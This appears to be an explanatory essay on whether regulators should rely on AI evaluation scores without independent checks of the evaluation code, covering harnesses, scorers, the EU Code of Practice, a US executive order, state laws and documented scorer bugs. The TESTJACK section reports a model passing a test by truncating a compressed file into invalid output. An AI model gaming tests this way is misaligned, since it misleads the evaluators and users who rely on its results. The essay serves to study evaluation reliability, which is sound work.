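# Should AI evaluation code be independently verified before regulators rely on its results?

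## What evaluation code is and what it does

AI evaluation code is software that sends questions or tasks to a model, collects and marks the answers, and calculates the score that goes into a report. AI developers use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, and governments have begun to use them too. Like any software, evaluation code can contain errors, which raises the question of whether someone who didn't write it should have to check it before a regulator acts on the result.

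In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised stronger security for any model that solves at least half of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its newest model solves 99, one short of the threshold, so the developer reports 49.5% and releases the model under the old safeguards. The developer's own program marked each attempt as solved or unsolved, and nobody outside the company has read that program.

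Safety policies rely partly on in-house tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, lists an "Internal AI research evaluation suite" among the tests for its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The later card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes one of these internal suites and a "Safety Level determination" in the same part of the document.

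A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is the program that sends the items to the model, collects the outputs and passes them to the scorer, which marks each output right or wrong. A scorer can be a conventional program or a second AI model. "Evaluation code" includes the harness, the scorer, any software environment the model works in, and the scripts that do the statistics. All of this code should implement the evaluation protocol, which is the written specification of items, prompts, settings, scoring and analysis. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide of July 2026, which is backed by nine countries and the European Union, also defines evaluation code as the code that implements the protocol.

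### One question through the pipeline

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models independently of their developers, used it in *Why benchmarking is hard* because it is about as simple as a benchmark gets. Even so, each question passes through eight or nine stages before it contributes to a percentage. The stages are much the same in two open-source harnesses, EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, whose documentation supplies most of the detail below. LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes the EleutherAI harness as a chain from dataset to results.

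The harness begins by loading the item and its correct answer. Someone has already chosen which items to run, and readers can't see that choice in the final percentage. Epoch AI points out that when OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 problems, it ran only 477 because of infrastructure trouble. Evaluators also hold items back on purpose. Those who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model should do so on one part of the benchmark and report results on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20 to 30% of items for the final run, so the score on a 200-item benchmark would be based on 40 to 60 items.

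Next, a template adds instructions to the question. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries and found that each presents the same GPQA-Diamond question differently. The system message in the table is a standing instruction placed before the question, and temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.

| Library | What the prompt asks for | System message | Default temperature |
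|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Step-by-step thinking, no set answer format | None | 0 for models reached online |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line in a set format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | A last line in a set format | A one-line generic instruction | 0.5 |

How much the prompt and settings affect scores depends on the model. When Epoch AI varied prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. Older models were far more sensitive. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of maintaining EleutherAI's evaluation harness, reports that Mistral-7B scored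 50.1% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another. The same change lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's score from 38.0% to 26.6%, so the choice of style changed the gap between the two models.

The harness then sends the prompt and settings to the model. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and the evaluator sets how many tokens (fragments of words) they can produce. This limit is seldom reported with the headline score. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens to handle GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosting companies from its comparison because they cap the output below that.

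For multiple-choice items, EleutherAI's harness can take the option to which the model gives the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. Many commercial models do not expose those probabilities, so evaluators have to use written answers. Sometimes the connection fails or the reply breaks off, and evaluators must decide how to score the failed call. In its comparison of hosting companies, Epoch AI retried up to three times and then marked the item wrong. For the results on its public site, it keeps retrying until the errors are gone, except in pathological cases. Both policies are defensible, and they can produce different scores for the same model.

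If the model gives its answer as a letter at the end of three paragraphs, the code has to find that letter, usually by searching for a fixed pattern of characters. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the standard pattern-matching scorers mark an output wrong when the expected pattern is missing, regardless of whether the model could answer the question. As LM Evaluation Harness' *Scoring & Metrics* shows, EleutherAI's harness lets an evaluator run a strict and a lenient search on the same outputs and report either result. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference, Inspect's numeric matching removes currency signs and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign, since "60%" could mean 60 or 0.6. An answer of "60%" therefore fails against a target of 60.

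For GPQA-Diamond, scoring now only requires comparing two letters. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. Free-text answers are harder to score because the best automatic tools for telling whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are the models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Many evaluations accept it and use a second model as grader, so the score depends partly on which grader is chosen. In one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names another model, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in its tutorial. The score also depends on the grader's instructions. Anthropic published the instructions it used for one search benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, in the Opus 4.5 card, so outsiders can read them in that case.

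After scoring, the code combines the items, and the main decision is what to divide by. The UK AI Security Institute works through an example with four items. The model gets one right and one wrong, the scorer crashes on the third, and the grader returns a verdict on the fourth that the code cannot read. Inspect leaves the last two out and reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the third item had instead failed while the model was still working, and the evaluator had switched on an option to score unfinished work, it could have counted as wrong, making the accuracy 1/3. By design, garbled output counts against the model when it comes from the tested model, but removes the item from the calculation when it comes from the grader. In the invented case, if the grader had failed on four of the 101 tasks marked unsolved, leaving them out would give 99 out of 196, or 50.5%, which is over the threshold even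 though the model did nothing differently.

An average score also depends on how the evaluator calculates it. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covers 57 school and professional subjects with different numbers of questions. Averaging over all questions and averaging the 57 subject scores give results several percentage points apart, according to Biderman and colleagues. Reports often omit which method the evaluator used.

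Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators often run each item several times and need a rule for combining the attempts. Let *p* be the chance of success on one attempt and *k* the number of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that every attempt succeeds, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its pass^k is about 42% and its pass@k is about 98%. Which measure suits a safety threshold depends on the danger, since an attacker may need only one success. If evaluators don't choose a rule, the software's default applies. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness scores only the first attempt by default, according to its documentation, whereas Inspect takes the mean, as the UK AI Security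 Institute's *Scoring Metrics* page explains. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the newest models solved 55% of a private set of hacking tasks at least once in ten attempts. An average over the same attempts would almost certainly have been lower.

Statistical analysis, if it is done at all, comes next. If the 200 tasks in the invented case are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval around 49.5% runs from roughly 43% to 56%, which extends well above and below the threshold. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between the variation from running the same questions again and the variation from using a new set of questions. A bare "plus or minus" does not show which one the analyst meant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a more elaborate statistical model for measuring uncertainty in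 its publication AI 800-3. NIST applied it to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

Finally, a person or the software selects the headline result. Inspect's log listing shows the first metric of the first scorer unless the evaluation's author chooses another. The UK AI Security Institute warns that this default can show the wrong metric, for example when a scorer lists its standard error before its accuracy.

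Much of the detail about these choices exists only in the code, although in principle the protocol settles them all in advance. Biderman and colleagues found that most publications leave out crucial parts of the method. They compare this to a game of telephone, in which each new group rebuilds the benchmark from an incomplete account of the last version. Some popular benchmarks predate today's models and have no authoritative code for testing them. Biderman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release the exact evaluation code with their results.

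### When the model acts

Many of the evaluations that bear on safety now test agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps to complete a task. A common format is the capture-the-flag task. In the example from the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial, the harness places the model in an isolated Linux machine that contains a hidden string of text, the flag. The model can run commands and Python code, and by default it gets up to three submissions and 30 messages. The scorer passes the model if its submitted answer contains the flag.

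Other tasks have no simple answer to search for, so a program inspects the state of the environment after the model has finished. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Such a check can only recognise the end states its author anticipated. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached what Anthropic judged to be a better result for the customer than the expected one.

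Agent evaluations therefore contain much more code than a multiple-choice test: the simulated machine, the tools, the time and message limits, the end-state check, and the scaffold. The scaffold is the software that lets the model call tools and feeds the results back to it, and it is the part least visible in a headline score. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts the SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

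### Who can read the code

Anyone can download and read EleutherAI's harness or Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect with Meridian Labs and supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations for it. Singapore's Moonshot, a third framework, also comes with public benchmarks installed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends such shared frameworks partly because they reduce the errors that occur in one-off code and make it easier for others to repeat a test.

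Only employees and outsiders to whom the company grants access can inspect a developer's internal harness. This is partly for practical reasons. Biderman and colleagues concede that evaluation code is often tied to a company's internal systems, though they cite OpenAI's release of simple-evals as evidence that a developer can separate the two with effort. Developers have a better reason to keep test questions and answers secret, because a model that has seen them in training will score too high, but this reason applies much less to the code that calculates the pass rate.

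An evaluation can also keep some of its code private while running on an open harness. According to the talk notes *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, Inspect runs nearly all of AISI's automated evaluations, and its users include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these organisations can write private tasks and scorers on top of the public framework. Someone who has read all of Inspect's code may still know nothing about the few dozen lines of scoring code that decided whether a particular hacking task counted as solved.

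### The parties involved

A model's developer usually tests it first, most often and with the fullest access. Biderman and colleagues complain that the field has in effect let developers "grade their own homework", at a time when good scores help attract customers and investment. For an unreleased model, the developer's results may be the only ones.

Outside evaluators such as Epoch AI run their own tests, generally through the same paid interface that customers use. They control their own code, including the harness and settings (Epoch AI uses Inspect for its internal runs), but they can't see the developer's evaluation code.

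AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK has AISI, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The Opus 4.5 system card lists both as outside testers of that model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a CAISI draft released for comment in January 2026, gives voluntary guidance on benchmark testing to technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI. NIST has since begun to do some scoring itself. Under a voluntary programme that Defense One (2026) described in July, it supplies the metrics, the scoring and test data that developers have not seen, at first for image analysis only.

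Finally, the regulator is the public authority that can impose requirements on a developer because of a score. It might never run a test itself. In the invented case, it would receive the 49.5% figure and the developer's description of how the company arrived at it.

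## Where AI rules rely on test scores

A regulator can use a score like 49.5% in several ways, and the damage from an error in the evaluation code depends on the use. Rules rely on a score most heavily when reaching a threshold triggers a duty or an official label. A low enough score can also exempt the developer from some duties. Officials or company staff may instead weigh the score with other evidence, such as expert opinion or trials with human participants. Some rules only require the developer to disclose the score.

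Suppose the scorer in the invented case missed two hacking tasks that the model had solved, so the correct score was 101 out of 200 instead of 99.

| Use of the score | Effect of missing two solved tasks |
|---|---|
| Trigger at 50% | The stronger security never becomes due |
| Exemption below 50% | The developer escapes duties that the model should carry |
| Weighed with other evidence | The error matters if the other evidence is thin or points the same way |
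| Disclosed only | Readers get a wrong number, and nothing follows automatically |

An error in the other direction, which credits the model with tasks it didn't solve, mostly harms the developer, so developers have a good reason to look for it and less reason to look for the errors in the table.

### A classified benchmark in the United States

The clearest example of a rule triggered by test scores is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register (2026) published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs several departments to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the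 decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), interprets the order as giving the Director both roles.

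The label triggers a request that developers can decline, not a legal duty. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for the label, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. Under the order, this section cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or permit. However, developers cannot decline the label itself, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

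Developers may not learn how the NSA arrived at the label. The order provides for sharing assessments with them "as appropriate", so, as Breaking Defense points out, they may or may not hear the result. A company that suspected a scoring bug might have no score to dispute. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer would need some other legal ground to challenge a mistaken label.

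It is less certain how much the voluntary design limits the government in practice. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. But it also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows this may feel it has to comply with a request from the NSA.

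The order doesn't require anyone to test the scorer, repeat a run or review the benchmark's code before the Director relies on a result. The Congressional Research Service says the order also leaves unclear who does what in technical work such as benchmark development. The Federation of American Scientists sees the main weakness as one agency both setting and applying the standard, with no technically capable outsider able to catch errors. It proposes that the Department of Defense bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

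There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, including that published tasks might help attackers. The proposal would still allow independent checks, because the people who check the code can hold clearances too. But it only partly solves the independence problem. The research centres would be independent of the developers, but the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already has contracts with them. The federation also accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, and 30 days is a short period.

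The departments had until 1 August to finish. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September the White House had still not published it (CBS News 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. These public accounts do not show that the NSA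 has arranged for anyone to check the code.

### Scores that lift duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations. Companies that sign the Code report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show compliance by other means.

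Appendix 2.2 of the Code can lift duties based partly on low test scores. It lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as cyber offence. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, within a "negligible margin of error". The signatory can disregard a small increase that does not materially raise the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no other difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

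A model that qualifies does not need an independent outside evaluation for that risk. The signatory does not have to give outside evaluators free access to study the model after release, or publish a summary of its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it sends to the AI Office. If the model qualifies on every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the report's six-monthly updates. It must still assess the risks itself, send the AI Office the report, and justify its use of the exemption there.

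This arrangement is somewhat circular because a developer can use the scores to help qualify for an exemption from outside evaluation, and can produce them without any outsider taking part. The European Commission's Code does hold these benchmarks to the same quality standard as other evaluations in a full risk assessment, so how much protection remains depends on that standard and on who enforces it.

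A fault that takes ten points off both models' scores doesn't change which model ranks higher, but a fault that affects only the new model can. Suppose the reference model solves 100 of 200 tasks. The new model could solve 115, but it reasons at greater length and hits an output limit on 15 of them. Both models then score 50%, and the new one meets the condition on scores. A bug that adds 15 tasks to the reference model's total has the same effect. So does a broken test environment that makes the hardest tasks impossible for any model, because a more capable model would gain its lead on those tasks.

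The Code sets no numerical threshold for "negligible". If each model were tested on its own random set of 200 tasks and scored near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ten percentage points either way. Using the same tasks for both usually narrows the interval, but a real gain of a few points could still go undetected. Appendix 2.2 addresses this by calling for signatories to use a safety margin wide enough to allow for "measurement errors". That works for random variation because an analyst can estimate its size, but there is no sensible way to choose a margin for an undiscovered bug.

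The Code also exempts signatories from the commitment to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The commitment does not specify how to establish that a model is inferior, but a benchmark comparison is an obvious way. A faulty harness could then make a model look inferior when it is not, and leave it without the protection it needs.

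After release, the general rule on updating the Model Report applies to such a fault only if someone discovers it. The company must then update the report within a reasonable time if there are grounds to think that the case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for instance because the assessment was materially inaccurate.

### What the Code asks of the evaluations

Appendix 3.1 of the European Commission's Code requires evaluations in a full risk assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results are a fair indication of how the model behaves outside the test. It is part of validation, which is evidence that an evaluation is adequate for the decision it informs. Verification is narrower and provides evidence only that the evaluation code does what its protocol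 specifies.

The Code does not separately require verification, though its requirement for internal validity comes close. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. A scorer that rejects correct answers would not meet this requirement. The glossary's examples of how a company might demonstrate internal validity include large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and detailed inspection of the model's outputs, which can expose a bad scorer. The examples do not include reviewing the code or running a known-answer test, in which the evaluator feeds the code inputs whose correct score is known in advance.

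The glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Re-execution, or running the same code again, is enough to show that. It catches unstable results and missing settings but not consistent scoring errors. For example, a scorer that marks "60%" wrong when the target is 60 will make the same mistake on every run.

The Code's glossary lists several ways to show reproducibility. Independent third parties can review or reproduce the work. The company can securely release "adequate amounts" of its evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office, along with details of the computing environment. Or it can use publicly available interfaces, technical standards and tools. This passage comes closer than any other in the Code to letting a regulator check evaluation code, but the examples follow the words "may be shown by" and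 are joined by "and/or", so no particular one is required. A developer could run a private scorer on top of a public harness such as Inspect and argue that it had used a public tool. Even if a company gives its code to the AI Office, the Code doesn't require anyone there to read it.

Appendix 3.4 addresses bugs more directly. Evaluation teams must have enough time to debug their work, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. They must also have engineering support to inspect the results and fix any bugs or model refusals that could produce "artificially lowered capability estimates". This wording covers only errors that lower scores. That makes sense for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a score that is too low can hide a danger, and a developer has its own reasons to correct one that is too high.

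The one-sided wording fits less well elsewhere. Under Appendix 2.2, an inflated score for the reference model makes the exemption easier to obtain. Signatories must also test how well their safeguards work, and a high score on those tests is reassuring. If a scorer counted every dropped connection as a refusal to help with a weapon, the safeguard would look stronger than it is. A clause about "artificially lowered capability estimates" covers neither error. The general requirement of internal validity covers both, but it sets no requirement for money or staff. Because Appendix 3.4 is a rule about resources, a team with a generous debugging budget complies whether or not it finds the bugs. The team also has no duty to report the ones it does find.

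The quality standard in Appendix 3 also doesn't apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run at set points in development, between full assessments. The results help determine whether a company examines a risk more closely. The company must still do a full assessment before putting the model on the market, so an error in a lighter-touch evaluation would mainly delay attention to a risk during development.

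The AI Office gets some material for judging a score. The Model Report must explain how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples reveal gross failures but little else. If a scorer gets 10 of 200 items wrong, five random samples have about a 23% chance of including at least one of the errors. For a 95% chance, the AI Office would need about 50 samples. In the invented case, where two missed tasks put the model on the wrong side of the threshold, five samples would include at least one of the two about 5% of the time. The European Commission's Code lets the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of samples. To find scoring errors, the office would also need the score given to each one, which the list of required material does not specifically include.

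The Code's main safeguard against relying on the developer alone is Appendix 3.5, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. Apart from the exemption for similarly safe models, a signatory is excused if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

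These evaluators test the model but are not assigned to check the developer's evaluation code. The information they should receive includes test sets and past results where appropriate, but does not expressly include that code. An outside test can still expose an error if it measures the same thing and gets a different result. If the two tests use different tasks or settings, the discrepancy could have many explanations.

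The Code's definition of "independent" excludes anyone who depends on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management. But in June 2026, nearly a year after the Code was published, the AI Office was still developing detailed requirements for independence and qualifications. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on these requirements, planned for July.

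### Thresholds that developers set themselves

The European Commission's Code also requires signatories to set their own thresholds. For each of the main risks, they must define "systemic risk tiers" that are based on capabilities, are measurable, and include at least one tier the model has not reached. When applying these tiers, they must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that miss some of what the model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frontier safety frameworks with such thresholds before the Code existed.

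Most of these thresholds describe what a model could do, and a benchmark score is only indirect evidence that a model has reached one. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for biology at the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. An automated evaluation result above a preset indicator level can lead to a "deep dive" with slower and more expensive methods. An internal advisory group then considers the evidence as a whole. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level.

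Under these frameworks, companies therefore weigh scores with other evidence in the final decision, but at the screening stage the automated score is close to a trigger for gathering better evidence. That evidence will probably correct a false alarm, but a wrongly low score may mean that nobody gathers it. Neither OpenAI's framework, in that version, nor Google DeepMind's requires independent verification of the evaluation code before the company relies on a screening result.

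Anthropic has twice accepted stronger obligations without a test result showing that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In November 2026 an amended filing for its planned share offering stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Anthropic said it relied on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

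Checking the evaluation code would not have changed that conclusion, which is a fair reason not to treat verification as essential to every threshold. But expectation is a much better reason to accept a duty than to avoid one. To show that its model is still below a threshold, a developer needs evidence about the actual model, and test scores are a large part of that evidence.

### Disclosure laws, audits and pending bills

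US state laws make these company frameworks public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that. The law does not require developers to release their evaluation code or show that anyone has tested the code.

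SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly published a score from a faulty scorer would have a defence. A court might one day have to decide whether it is reasonable to publish a safety-critical score from code that nobody else has checked.

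New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A wrong test score would not obviously count as a critical safety incident unless it led to one.

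Illinois goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Whether they catch scoring errors will depend on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework can confirm that it ran the promised hacking test, obtained 49.5% and applied the rule for scores below 50%. The auditor would find full compliance without examining the scoring code. To find the two missed tasks, the auditor would also have to check the score itself.

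The same uncertainty affects the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that those controls work, and have a board committee oversee it all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that this creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called the accord morally binding. Companies use evaluation code to monitor capabilities, so an auditor could reasonably check it, but these commitments don't specifically call for that.

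The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If the companies choose to write rules on testing evaluation code, the January standards would be a natural place for them.

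The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but the argument is still a good one. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. An audit that accepted every test score without checking it would fit that description.

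Congress has not yet put any of this into federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals for frontier AI as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If officials based that approval on test scores, a scoring error could lead them to approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If those evaluators had the right to read the evaluation code, they would have closer access to it than any outside tester has now.

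## How evaluation code produces wrong scores

People who have closely checked evaluation code have found errors in the scorers, the tasks, the software that runs the tasks and the final statistics. Some errors lowered scores and others raised them. Nearly all the documented cases come from mathematics and programming benchmarks, where outsiders can see at least some of the items and often the code.

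### A scorer that failed the answer key

MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics with 5,000 test problems, each with a reference solution. Marking the answers by program is tricky because the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 2/4. The scoring method Math-Verify checks whether the model's final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. EleutherAI's evaluation harness includes a version of Math-Verify.

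In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used that harness to study what happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. They noticed a problem with the scorer, which gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. After they worked with the harness's developers to correct the code, the reference solutions scored 100%. They warn that results produced by this part of the harness before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

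The bug lowered scores, but it is hard to tell by how much for any particular model. The scorer rejected roughly 1,500 correct solutions out of 5,000. If it also rejected 30% of a model's correct answers, a model that solved 60% of the problems would score 42%. But the loss probably depended on how each model wrote its answers. A model that more often wrote answers in forms the scorer accepted would score higher than an equally able competitor.

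### Tasks with wrong answers

A scorer can work perfectly and still mark correct work wrong if the benchmark's reference answer is wrong. This happened on a large scale in SciCode, a set of 80 research-level problems in mathematics and the natural sciences. For each problem, the model writes numerical code in several steps, and the harness runs that code against test cases. The UK AI Security Institute includes SciCode in its collection of evaluations for Inspect. By mid-2026, the best models had scores clustered at or just below 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%, the same as its predecessor.

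Hu, Deng and colleagues suspected that the SciCode benchmark had errors, so they had domain experts check all 65 of its test problems (*SCICODE-VERIFIED*, 2026). They found 263 defects. One was a problem with no unique correct answer, which they dropped. Of the other 262, 192 made the scorer reject correct solutions and only 8 made a test too lenient. The rest did not affect scores.

The most common defect, with 77 cases, was that the scorer required a convention the instructions didn't specify. One problem asks for a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors. Flipping a sign in the last step doesn't change the product, but the scorer accepted only the flipped version. In another 33 cases the reference answer was wrong, and 22 depended on details of how a program generates random numbers. Hu and colleagues judge that only someone who knows the relevant physics or mathematics could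 recognise 150 of the 192 score-lowering defects. A software engineer reviewing the code would probably have missed them.

SciCode's scoring rules increased the effect of the defects. Each step builds on earlier ones, and a model gets credit for a whole problem only if it passes every step. The defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and repaired benchmarks with the same harness. The models' scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on single steps and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. The table gives whole-problem scores for five of the twelve models.

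| Model | Original SciCode | Repaired SciCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 17.2% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 70.3% |

The ranking also changed. Seed 2.1 Pro led on the original benchmark and came sixth on the repaired one. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview grew from two problems to eight. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

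Some of the rise could have come from repaired instructions that made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues say they added only what a well-posed problem needs, and a second expert checked each change. For four models, they traced all 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction. This is good evidence that the corrections caused the gains, although it doesn't show that every corrected problem is as hard as its author intended. But where the original instructions allowed two valid conventions and the scorer accepted only one, a model could get the science right and fail for using the other.

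### Tests that accept bad work

Programming benchmarks also often accept incorrect submissions, because their tests check only what the test writers thought of. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for submissions that pass the official tests but don't do what the task asked.

For each passing submission, a language model lists the requirements in the task's instructions and looks for any that the submission may have broken. It then writes a new test for the suspected fault. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A second language model rejects tests that check for something the instructions don't require.

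Yao and colleagues applied this to 8,862 attempts by leading models on five programming benchmarks, three of which were designed to avoid weak tests. The official tests passed 4,487 attempts. The new tests refuted 1,545 of those (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one refuted attempt, the official test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. The model's program passed by cutting bytes off the end of the file until it was small enough, even though the result was no longer a valid compressed file.

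The 33.2% figure may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, the system examined only submissions that had passed, so it could lower the success rate but not raise it. If these benchmarks also reject correct work, as SciCode did, the true rate is higher. Second, language models wrote and reviewed the new tests, so some of the refutations may be wrong, although anyone can rerun the test behind each one.

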